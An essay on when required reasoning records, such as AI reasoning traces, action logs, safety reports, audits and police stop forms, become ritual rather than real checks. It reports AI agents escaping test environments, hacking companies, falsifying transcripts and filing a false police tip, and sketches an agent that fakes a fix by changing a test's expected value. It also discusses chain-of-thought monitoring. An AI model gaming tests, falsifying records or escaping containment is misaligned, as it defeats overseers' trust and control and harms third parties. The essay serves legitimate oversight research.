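# When required reasoning records become ritual instead of oversight

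## What reasoning records are and who requires them

A reasoning record is any text or log kept to show why a decision was made or why a system is considered safe. Familiar examples include inspectors' reports, doctors' notes and a bank's written reasons for refusing a loan. Artificial intelligence has added new kinds, because AI systems now do long stretches of work that nobody watches, and lawmakers, customers and developers want written records to judge by afterwards. Sociologists who study organisations have shown that when people are required to give written reasons, they can learn to produce paperwork that satisfies whoever checks it but no longer shows what happened. To judge whether this is happening with AI, we first need to know what the records are, who makes them and who is required to make them.

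Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files as well as answer questions) to repair a billing program that fails one of its automatic tests. Half an hour later, the agent reports that the test passes. It leaves a page or two of text in which the model worked on the problem, reasoning that the totals were off by a cent and the rounding was probably at fault, so it should correct the rounding. The software that runs the agent has separately kept a timed list of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the lines it changed. The model's developer has also published a report on the model, which includes how often it cheats at coding tasks in tests.

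An engineer now has to decide whether to use the repair. Suppose the list of changes shows that the agent never touched the rounding code and only altered the total that the test expected. The repair is then bogus, but the written reasoning reads well, so the engineer would find out only by comparing it with the list. If the agent did edit the rounding code, the engineer still can't tell from the list whether the model found the fault or stumbled on a change that passed the test. The developer's report doesn't help in either case, because it describes how the model behaves across many tests and doesn't cover this repair.

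### The records and their readers

The text that the model writes while working towards an answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers run automatic monitors over traces, and people read the ones that a monitor flags or an investigator asks for. What they hope to find there is intent: a plan to cheat, say, before the cheating shows up in the result. At OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, report that reading traces has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour, and warn that this may not survive new training methods or even continued scaling. (Whether a trace truly reflects how the model reached its answer is a question of its own.)

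The action log is useful as evidence mainly because the surrounding software produces it, not the model. Engineers, auditors and incident investigators read it to find out what happened and in what order. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes extending it into a tamper-evident ledger that also covers the people around the system. In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer follows mortgage advice from a bank's chatbot, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompt templates and settings it used, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who had approved the release. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many companies these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and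 email threads. The bank's list doesn't include the chatbot's reasoning, and the reasons recorded in the ledger would be those people gave for approvals and waivers.

The developer's staff also write safety documents for regulators, customers and the public. A system card describes a model and its test results at release. A safety framework sets out how the company assesses and limits dangerous capabilities in general, and a risk report applies this kind of assessment to particular models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ojewale and colleagues call system cards and similar documents "curated and static" because people compile them, often by hand, from internal notes and dashboards, and each describes a system as it was at one release. Outside readers therefore see the evidence that the developer selected.

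In a real case from July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the outside investigators worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, some of which the agents had partly falsified. Nobody was reading this record at the time of the break-in. OpenAI's own report concluded that its trace monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier.

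### How a model comes to write its reasoning down

A language model produces text one small piece at a time and can work out only so much in a single pass. It can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input so that the next step can build on it. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares this to a schoolchild's use of scratch paper. Researchers formalised the idea as the "scratchpad" in 2021 and as "chain of thought", the name still used, in 2022. Developers now train models to work this way. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the most advanced models learn to generate step-by-step reasoning before they give a final answer.

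Reasoning traces interest AI safety researchers because people can read them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argues that the architecture forces a model to put its reasoning into words on difficult tasks, and considers this lucky. Korbak adds that people could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning if traces drift away from legible English, if training puts pressure on what they contain, or if developers move to designs that reason in strings of numbers instead of words.

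This account does not describe the model as writing for a reader. The model produces a trace while working through a problem, and the trace becomes a record only when someone keeps it and uses it to make judgments. An official who drafts a memo of reasons, by contrast, knows that it will go on file. This difference matters when comparing AI traces with human paperwork, but it may not last, since a model can come to treat its trace as something that others will read.

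Most outsiders never see the full reasoning. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) observed that users of OpenAI's o3 model tended to see only a "sanitized summary" of its chain of thought. It argued that this is more than a technical choice, because it determines whether the people who depend on a system, and the auditors who must evaluate it after release, can interpret what it does. The engineer with the billing program probably has a full action log from the company's own machines but only a summary of the reasoning.

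### What the law requires in December 2026

Of the major laws covered here, only the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logs, and that duty doesn't apply yet. It covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade students or help to run a power grid. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists these providers' duties as comprehensive technical documentation under Article 11, and logging and record-keeping under Articles 12 and 18. The logging must be automatic, and Ojewale and colleagues summarise its purpose as letting regulators verify that a system operated as intended and within the rules. In certain cases, including biometric systems, an independent assessor designated by a member state examines the documentation. In other cases, the provider's own staff do most of the checking.

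The Act also requires transparency towards users, but it leaves the form of an explanation open. Verma and colleagues point out that the Act treats explainability as essential but gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it in an audit. A provider could choose to log its model's reasoning traces, but no article requires it to.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, shows that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the articles on documentation and logs. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone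 systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

General-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents, come under separate duties that already apply. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the July amendment left these duties unchanged. A company can show that it meets them by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. For the most capable models, signatories commit to send the EU's AI Office a model report that sets out the risks, the measures against them and the company's reasons for going ahead. They also commit to give independent evaluators access to a model's chains of thought, where these exist. This commitment comes closer to covering the trace than anything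 else in these instruments, but it only promises access under a voluntary code and creates no general duty to keep or file traces.

In the United States, the states impose these duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and places most of its requirements on those with revenues above $500 million a year. These larger developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report containing *summaries* of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can use a system card for this report.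 They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models, and report any critical safety incident to the office within 15 days.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these California requirements almost word for word. It shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each item, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. Under the Act, those rules may add reporting requirements, including for information provided after an incident, so New York could demand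 more than summaries without passing another law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents and whatever else the audit reasonably needs, though the developer may forbid note-taking and copying. The developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. Dougherty (2026) reported the lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

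| Instrument | Applies from | What must exist in writing | Action logs? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in products) | Technical documentation | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Open for signature since 2025 | Safety framework, model reports | No general duty | None of its own |
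| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework, transparency reports, risk summaries, incident reports | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and audit report | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

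None of these laws requires a developer to keep its models' reasoning traces, and the state laws don't require action logs either. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) objects that the states make developers report incidents without specifying what inquiry follows or what evidence they must keep. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. It's hard to see how a company would establish that without detailed logs, and probably traces too. Yet the California and New York laws only tell developers to keep the unredacted version of any document they published with redactions, for five years, and let them decide whether to keep the underlying evidence.

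Traces could become a legal matter by one indirect route. All the major developers' frameworks started as voluntary policies, but California can now impose a civil penalty on a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and New York will be able to do the same from 1 January 2027. If a company's framework promised to monitor reasoning traces, the attorney general could enforce that promise. The company could also remove the promise, provided it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. Otherwise, companies decide for themselves whether to keep and read traces, as OpenAI did with its monitor.

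### Accountability when nobody can monitor the system

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter think this leaves too much to chance. *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They start from the events of 2026, citing the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers and submitted a false tip to a real police department, and a Google Gemini model that escaped a third party's test environment and hacked several companies.

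Their thesis doesn't depend on the reasoning trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. That evidence includes action logs, which may be enough for many purposes. The bank with the bad mortgage advice could trace the fault to an unapproved release without using the model's reasoning. The 2026 incidents are harder to trace because no person approved a break-in. A log can show that an agent entered someone else's server, but investigators look in the reasoning trace for signs of whether it did so by accident or by plan. The answer affects what the developer should have foreseen and what it has to fix.

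According to Ojewale and colleagues, accountability requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them, possible consequences, and records that make both actions and justifications traceable. The state laws provide a named company, an attorney general and a fine, but they rely on whatever records the company decided to keep.

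## What makes a check a ritual

Even a complete set of a company's records can't help an attorney general find out what its models did if the company would have written the same records whatever the models had done. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from sociologists, who began describing it in schools, hospitals and companies in the 1970s.

### Formal structure and the work behind it

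In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out to explain why organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures that don't seem to govern what their staff do. Researchers who studied workplaces kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. These findings cast doubt on the usual explanation, which goes back to Max Weber, that formal structure spreads because it coordinates complicated work well.

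Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations also adopt structures because society regards those structures as the mark of a properly run organisation. They called such beliefs "myths", meaning rules about the proper means to some end that people take for granted without checking whether the means work. A myth in this sense needn't be false. An organisation that follows such a rule gains legitimacy, which brings funding and customers and protects it against charges of negligence.

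One of their examples resembles a modern safety document. A company hires economists to write econometric analyses of its plans, which perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes. The analyses still help convince investors and customers that the plans are sound. If a plan fails, the managers can cite the analyses as proof that they decided prudently.

The required structure often fits the work badly. A government curriculum may be wrong for the pupils in the room, and managers who insisted on following it closely would mostly produce a public record of the mismatch. So organisations let the work differ from the official structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Professionals work out of their managers' sight, and goals stay vague. Hospitals promise treatment rather than cures, and try to ignore information on cure rates. The organisation keeps functioning because people assume that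 everyone else is acting in good faith and politely overlook discrepancies. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also tend to accept credentials at face value. Inspections still happen because society expects them, but they become rare and ceremonial, because a serious inspection implies that somebody may not be doing their job.

Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and take its maker to court, but they can't discredit a high-school graduate as easily. A claim that an AI model won't cause a catastrophe is more like the graduate than the car, because nobody can wait to see whether the catastrophe happens.

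The paper is theoretical and contains no data of its own. It ends by suggesting experiments, such as testing whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans came with econometric projections. It takes no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse than tightly run ones.

Meyer and Rowan described decoupling as a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, wrote when organisations were under growing pressure to do what their policies promised. They added a gap between means and ends, where staff carry out the policy but it fails to serve its purpose. According to Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, they consider this second gap increasingly common, especially where the goal is imprecise, as with diversity or sustainability, and nobody is sure what would achieve it.

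Power mentions companies whose only diversity effort is an annual half-day training session, recorded with attendance certificates. If a company files certificates for a session that nobody attended, it isn't following its own policy. If everyone attends but the company hires exactly as before, it is following the policy without achieving the policy's purpose. An inspector who counts attendees will catch the first problem but not the second.

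### Courts that accept the symbol

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied cases where the checker is a judge. American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up grievance procedures, evaluation systems and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that these structures became symbols of compliance within organisations and then influenced what judges understood compliance to be. The paper calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that the law is supposed to regulate supply part of its content. Compliance is symbolic when an employer adopts the visible forms without making the change that the law was meant to bring.

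Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined what this meant for the people who sued. They took a representative sample of federal court opinions on employment discrimination from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a case shifted the odds of an outcome. Some judges inferred from the mere presence of procedures that an employer had not discriminated, without meaningfully examining how those procedures operated. Employers fared much better when judges reasoned this way.

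It is less certain that the deference decided the cases. A judge who already thinks an employee's claim is weak may cite the anti-harassment policy as an extra reason, and a regression on written opinions can't easily distinguish this from deference that changed the outcome. Krieger, Best and Edelman also used the same data set as the 2011 article, so the two don't confirm each other independently. The mechanism is still useful because it differs from the one in Meyer and Rowan, where people politely avoid looking. These judges did look at the record and may have reached their verdicts sincerely, but they were applying a standard that employers had helped to write.

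### Audits that produce comfort

The phrase "rituals of verification" comes from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, who used it as the subtitle of his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. That book and his 1994 pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion*, grew out of Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s, when governments gave public bodies more independence and then brought in the methods of financial auditing to keep control of them. Medical, environmental, quality and value-for-money audits soon followed.

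Power argued that auditing mainly produced comfort. Maltby (2007), a hostile reader who quotes Power at length in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, picks out a passage where he says the mere "fact of audit" reduces anxiety, and another where he says submitting to an audit confers legitimacy whatever the auditors do. People tend to expect more from an audit than the auditors deliver, and Power thought this gap suited both auditors and regulators. Auditors could charge fees to match the high expectations, and regulators could point to a high level of assurance that didn't really exist.

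Power also noticed that auditors increasingly inspected an organisation's own system for checking its work instead of the work itself. Organisations that wanted to pass therefore built such systems, with forms, reporting lines and staff to run them. Power calls this making an organisation auditable. An organisation could become very auditable without getting any better at its job or being any more open about how badly it was doing.

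### How a trace becomes a fact

These early works did not explain why doctors, academics and civil servants complained bitterly about audits yet went on producing the paperwork, often in larger amounts than anyone had asked for. In his 2019 article, Power tries to explain this through the audit trail. To an accountant, an audit trail is the chain of documents that lets someone trace a figure in the published accounts back to the original receipt. Power treats it as a process that also changes the people who take part in it.

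The process starts when staff make what Power calls primary traces, such as a tick on a checklist, an answer on a questionnaire or an entry in a daybook. A primary trace has a standard form and leaves out most of the event, since otherwise nobody could add it to other traces. It describes an action for a particular institutional purpose, so it is never simply a record of what happened. Other staff then aggregate the traces into an account of how the whole organisation has performed, and may compress that account further into a score or a place in a ranking. With repetition, people stop seeing the account as a convention and treat it as fact. Power calls this taken-for-granted quality "facticity", and he insists that it has little to do with accuracy, since false numbers can acquire it too.

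He illustrates this with a story that he calls stylised but "not entirely fictional". The head of a company emails a university researcher to thank her for published work that helped him change how he manages his firm. She is pleased and thinks no more about it. Then her university has to start reporting the impact of its research on the outside world, and her dean urges her to build a case study around the email. She does so unwillingly, because she believes in research for its own sake and finds "impact" a crude idea. External evaluators give the case study the top score, the university ranks highly, and the dean, who says he shares her doubts, receives a bonus. Colleagues begin to call her "impactful" and ask for her advice. By the end she is looking for such emails, editing them into auditable form and helping others do the same.

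Power describes the researcher as feeling a "push" against a crude measure and a "pull" towards the recognition it brings. The push dominates at first, and people comply only because they must. As the paperwork becomes routine, they start trying to improve the measure instead of rejecting it. Eventually they use it in new settings without pressure from anyone. Power expects this to happen faster where the new traces resemble what staff already record, where staff already rate restaurants and track their health in private life, where they fear blame, and where specialists such as compliance officers have real power in the organisation.

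Power's researcher ends up reorganising part of her work around the paperwork. This is nearly the reverse of decoupling, in which Meyer and Rowan's teachers and doctors keep the paperwork away from their work so that they can get on with it. Power points to the deans of American law schools, who criticised published rankings of their schools as damaging but paid them more and more attention.

Power offers a model and one illustration here, not a study of real staff over time. He presents his propositions as hypotheses for others to test, and concedes that people probably never lose their critical distance entirely. In *Audit Culture*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2024) also describe gratification among people who score well on the chosen measures. This fits the "pull", but doesn't show that it overcomes people's critical distance.

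### The three links

The check fails at a different point in each theory. Certificates for an empty classroom don't depend on what anyone did. The judges in Edelman's research gave employers credit for having a procedure, regardless of what a closer look would have revealed. Meyer and Rowan note that governments keep funding schools almost automatically, whether or not the schools educate anyone, so even an honest bad verdict would change little. This suggests a working definition. A check is real only if the record depends on what was done, the verdict depends on the record, and what happens next depends on the verdict. A ritual of verification is a check that continues and gives assurance even though at least one of these links has failed.

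"Depends" needs to be more exact than that. A record is evidence about conduct only if it would probably have been different had the conduct been different. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(this record, if the conduct was sound) ÷ P(this record, if the conduct was unsound)

After seeing a record, a reader should multiply their prior odds that the conduct was sound by a ratio: how often such a record appears when conduct is sound, divided by how often it appears when conduct is not. A ratio of 20 is strong evidence that the conduct was sound. A ratio of 1 means the record appears equally often either way, so it should not change the reader's belief, however detailed or well written it is.

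The researcher's email shows how a ratio can fall sharply. The figures here are invented. Suppose that one researcher in five does work that changes something outside the university (odds of 1 to 4). Before the reporting rule, 40% of these researchers get a grateful email from a company, and so do 2% of the others. The ratio is 20, so an email raises the odds to 5 to 1 and the probability that the work had an effect from 20% to 83%. After the rule, everybody asks their contacts for emails, and 90% of the influential researchers have one, but so do 60% of the rest. The ratio drops to 1.5, and an email raises the probability only to 27%, even though every email is genuine.

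The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern described this effect when she wrote, about British universities, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Power quotes a related line of hers, that the "language of indicators takes over the language of service". The calculation shows that the damage occurs because turning the measure into a target improves the appearance of bad performers most. Good performers may well look better too, but they had less room to improve.

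The probability that a checker fails a bad record, minus the probability that it fails a good one, measures how far the verdict depends on the record. The other two links in the chain can be measured the same way: how much more often bad conduct than good conduct leaves a bad record, and how much more often a failing verdict than a passing one leads to action. If each step responds only to the step before it, the effect of bad conduct on the chance of action is the product of the three differences. With a fairly good difference of 0.8 at every link, the product is about 0.51. If the checker passes everything, the product is zero, however good the records are.

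The first step is to state what the check is supposed to give assurance about. Training certificates may be excellent evidence that staff attended a course. If an inspector reads them and the company disciplines people who stayed away, all three links hold and the check on attendance is real. But if the company presents the same certificates as assurance that it doesn't discriminate, the relevant conduct is its hiring, and the certificates would look the same whether or not it discriminated. Stating what the check is for lets the definition cover Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends, which it would otherwise miss.

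### Fraud, error and ordinary paperwork

A check can be a ritual without fraud, which requires a producer who knows the record is false and wants the checker to believe it. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent" and may even be the best way to get people to do good work under rules that don't suit the work. Ritual and fraud can also occur together. Maltby mentions the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after failing to detect the fraud at the energy company Enron. The fraud alone isn't enough to tell whether Andersen's audits were a ritual, which depends on whether the firm would have given an honest company a noticeably different opinion.

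A check can make honest mistakes without being a ritual. An inspector who finds nine faults out of ten has a working check with a known weakness. Someone who sees only the miss could easily take the check for a ritual, and someone who sees only one catch could overrate it. Seeing whether the verdicts depend on the difference between good and bad cases requires a range of both.

Bureaucracy can be slow, dull and excessive without being a ritual. After Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American companies account for their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in their books. Power reports that companies documented these controls far beyond what the law required, and links this to fear of blame. The extra work may have wasted money, but the check was still real if the files would have revealed a missing control and someone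 would have acted on it. A lot of other paperwork, such as an order form for office chairs, doesn't claim to check anything.

### Three awkward cases

An accurate record that nobody reads still reflects what was done, but no verdict can depend on it. If a company tells its customers that it logs everything its AI agents do, and they feel safer as a result, the logging is a ritual of verification. Somebody can still read the record later, as investigators did with the transcripts from the break-in at Hugging Face. If nobody had taken comfort from those transcripts beforehand, it would be fairer to call them an archive than a ritual. An unread record may also make people behave better, but only while they think someone might read it.

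A formulaic record is harder to classify when it still makes people careful. Power discusses the checklist airline pilots complete before take-off. Each tick accompanies an action in the cockpit and leaves a record for an auditor. He suggests that pilots accept these lists because pilots usually design them and they fit how crews already work. But when a new requirement is unrelated to existing work, staff may tick the boxes without doing the tasks.

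A tick on a pilot's checklist is formulaic, but it can still be evidence that a check was done. If pilots tick only after checking, an auditor can infer the check from the tick. If they tick from habit, a tick is almost as likely without a check as with one, and an airline that takes reassurance from completed lists is relying on a ritual. The list may still make flying safer, because reading it out prompts the crew to look at the instruments. Auditing the ticks can therefore be a ritual even when the checklist itself is useful, and stock phrases in police and hospital records raise the same issue. But completed lists don't prove that the prompting works. To test that, the airline would have to watch crews at work or count their errors with and without the list.

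The last case is a sincere report whose conclusion could only have been "safe". Its writers may have used tests too weak to expose a danger, filled in a template with only one possible conclusion, or worked for a manager who would have sent back any other conclusion. They believe what they wrote, and it may well be true. But a reader would see "safe" whether the system was safe or dangerous, so the conclusion carries no information. This is the most troublesome of the three cases because a reader can read every sentence and find nothing wrong.

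Parts of such a report may be more informative than its conclusion. Test scores, for example, could have come out differently even if the conclusion could not. The decision to publish can also be informative. If a developer shelves dangerous models and writes reports only on those it releases, every report will have the conclusion "safe", but the existence of a report will still be evidence that the model is safe. This holds only if the developer sometimes shelves a model, and a reader who has never seen that happen has little reason to assume it.

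A company can pay for a check on itself that it could fail. Maltby gives the example of Nike, which commissioned the accountants Ernst & Young to audit a factory in Vietnam. In 1997 the audit disclosed lethal dangers to the workers there.

### Arguments against the audit society

Power's critics use examples like this to argue that he made auditing look much emptier than it is. In *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, Humphrey and Owen (2000) reviewed *The Audit Society* critically but constructively. They debated his account of why auditing grew, what should count as an audit, what "auditable" means and how auditing relates to performance measurement. They ended by considering how auditing could play a more positive role in society than Power had generally allowed.

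Maltby is much harsher. She mainly objects that Power declined to define auditing, on the ground that how people use the idea matters, not what auditors do. This lets him count anything with "audit" in its name as evidence, which she mocks with the example of a personal trainer who offers a "diet & nutrition audit". She also finds his history thin. The English Exchequer was auditing public money in the twelfth century, so governments didn't simply borrow the practice from company accountants. In nineteenth-century Oldham, cotton companies with many small shareholders appointed some of them as amateur auditors, and local newspapers printed the accounts. Those shareholders relied on audits for accurate information, which is hard to reconcile with the view that auditing is a comforting show.

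Maltby's most damaging point concerns evidence. Power wrote in 2003 that the empirical challenge was to look for the negative consequences of auditing. A researcher who collects only audits that went wrong can't tell how often audits go wrong or whether something else caused the failures. Maltby reports that the political scientist Christopher Hood and colleagues called the audit explosion thesis a textbook case of this error, known as selecting on the dependent variable. Their 2004 study of public management in eight countries found that the role of auditing had declined.

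Maltby ends by asking who is complaining. The person who suffers in Power's work is a trained expert with her own filing cabinets, who resents no longer being trusted. The patients, students, investors and employees who might want a better audit hardly appear. Maltby calls the whole literature "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This is partly right, and it is a good reason not to treat the irritation of the audited as evidence that an audit is empty, because a check that works also annoys people, especially those it catches. But experts who resent being audited may still be right that the audit is empty.

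In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) accepts part of the criticism. He takes up three weaknesses that critics had raised: his focus on Britain, his selection of cases and the lack of a mechanism to explain why audits persist. He offers the audit trail model as an answer. The model addresses the lack of a mechanism well but does less about the selection of cases, because a model can't show how common something is until someone tests it on organisations chosen without regard to how their audits turned out.

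The evidence from eight countries counts against an explosion, meaning a large and general growth in auditing. It doesn't bear directly on whether a particular audit can reassure people without checking anything, which takes only one broken link and could have happened just as well in the twelfth-century Exchequer. The missing definition of an audit is also a problem for Power's broad thesis. Shore and Wright deal with it by treating audits as a family with resemblances, and they warn that auditing a company's consolidated accounts is very different from auditing a hospital's clinical practice. The three links can be applied to one check at a time, so using them doesn't require a definition of an audit.

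Power has also asked whether the thesis needs to change for digital records. *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) argues that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring. In the 2019 article, he conceded that his model would lose much of its force if organisations stopped adding traces up into accounts, as they might once software can search any trace against any other. An AI agent's action log is a trace of this sort. Praise doesn't motivate the software that writes the log, so Power's psychology of push and pull doesn't apply to the log itself, but it still applies to the people who decide what to log and who summarise the results for others.

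Power changed his mind most about whether auditing does any good. In the 2019 article he argues that audit trails are not inherently harmful. He borrows the sociologist Philip Selznick's idea that an abstract value has to become a technical routine before an organisation can act on it. The routine may distort the value, but without one the value may have no influence at all. His example is again Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies reduced it to box-checking, yet over time it made internal controls visible as something a company ought to have. He thinks crude student satisfaction surveys may have done something similar for the student experience.

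Power asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and his claim is about influence rather than verification. A rule that requires a safety report may lead a company to appoint a safety officer with a budget and a seat in meetings, and that officer may prevent harm that the report would never have revealed. To find out, a reviewer would have to look at what the officer got the company to change. If the company would have published the same report without the officer, the report isn't evidence of the officer's influence.

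## How people's recorded reasons turn into standard phrases

For decades, police officers in New York have had to record why they stopped someone on the street. They have filled in millions of forms, so researchers can measure how closely the stated reasons match the facts. Under the US Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Terry v. Ohio*, an officer who lacks the evidence for an arrest may still detain a person briefly, but only on a reasonable suspicion of crime. The officer must be able to point to specific facts about that person, not just a hunch.

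The police department's form, the UF-250, had a large blank space where officers wrote those facts in their own words, until tick boxes replaced it in the early 2000s. The change was partly a reform, because lawyers for people who had sued over street stops drew up the main boxes with the city, choosing grounds that courts had already accepted. On the front, an officer could tick "furtive movements", "fits description" or "casing" (studying a place or person before a crime). The back listed further circumstances, such as a high-crime area or the time of day.

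### Twenty boxes and 4.6 million stops

Fagan and Geller (2015), in *Following the Script*, analysed about 4.6 million of these forms from 2004 to 2012. Officers ticked between one and six of the twenty boxes on 95% of them. Ticking one to six boxes allows 60,459 combinations, so officers could have described a wide range of situations with the boxes alone.

Over the nine years, the average number of ticks per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8, and the share of stops with five or more ticks rose from 16.5% to 29.5%. Much of the growth came in the vaguest boxes. Officers gave evasive or furtive behaviour as a reason in about 40% of stops in 2004 and in over 60% by 2011. Better training in noticing and recording reasons may therefore not fully explain the rise.

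The "high crime area" box is the easiest to test, because the city also counts crimes. Fagan and Geller sorted the police precincts into fifths by crime rate and found that officers ticked the box about as often in the safest fifth as in the most dangerous, a little over half the time. A tick was therefore almost no evidence that the precinct had high crime (a likelihood ratio of about 1). A safe precinct can contain a dangerous corner, but the result was similar when Fagan repeated the analysis on census tracts, which are much smaller. *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (Grunwald and Fagan, 2019) later found that the officer's identity predicted the tick better than the area's crime rate did.

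Fagan and Geller also ran a broader test of whether the reasons officers gave carried real information about why they stopped people. They predicted the number of stops in each precinct and quarter from its population, racial makeup, social conditions, crime and police strength, then checked how much adding the reasons improved the predictions. For five of the seven groups of stops, the share of variation that the model explained rose by 10 percentage points or less. It rose much more for drug stops (from 29% to 52%) and trespass stops (from 30% to 57%). Even there the gain may mean little, because the box that best predicted drug stops was "drug transaction", which restates the suspicion without describing what anyone did.

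This second test is weaker than the first because it uses averages over whole precincts, and honest reasons could have similar averages across precincts. The test of the high-crime box doesn't have this problem because the researchers could compare the ticks directly with crime levels in the area.

### Writing after the decision

Officers fill in the form after the stop, when they know how it ended and may have talked it over with colleagues or a sergeant. In three out of four stops, they had watched the person for less than two minutes before stopping them. Fagan and Geller argue that officers under pressure to make many stops fall back on what psychologists call a script, a mental outline of how a familiar kind of event goes. Scripts spread between colleagues, who learn which accounts get through review.

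An officer who follows a script is not necessarily lying. At the trial in *Floyd v. City of New York*, one officer testified that a furtive movement could include changing direction, looking over one's shoulder, adjusting a belt, fidgeting and stuttering. An officer who reads the phrase that broadly can truthfully tick the box for nearly anyone who notices the police. Scheindlin (2013), the federal judge who heard the case, also found scripts in individual officers' paperwork. In one quarter of 2009, Officer Edgar Gonzalez ticked the same four boxes on 99% of his forms.

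Stops were 22% more likely to lead to an arrest when officers had not ticked "high crime area", and 18% more likely when they had not ticked "furtive movements". Officers may have ticked these boxes when they had little else to record. An officer who has watched a man try the handles of six parked cars doesn't need to add that the area has a high crime rate.

Going back to a blank space wouldn't necessarily fix this, because officers can also use stock phrases in free text. *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* discusses "blading", a term for turning the body to hide something. In one case, an officer applied the term to a large man sitting in a car who had to lift his shoulders to reach the console. A second officer was standing at the passenger window, so the movement could hardly have hidden anything.

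### What the reviewers looked for

After a nine-week trial, Scheindlin ruled that the city was liable for a widespread practice of unconstitutional stops. She found that officers had made at least 200,000 of 4.4 million stops without reasonable suspicion. The figure came from Fagan, the plaintiffs' expert witness, so the ruling and his article are not independent of each other. (An appeals court, the Second Circuit, took Scheindlin off the case that autumn over the appearance of partiality. It did not overturn her findings, and the city later dropped its appeal.)

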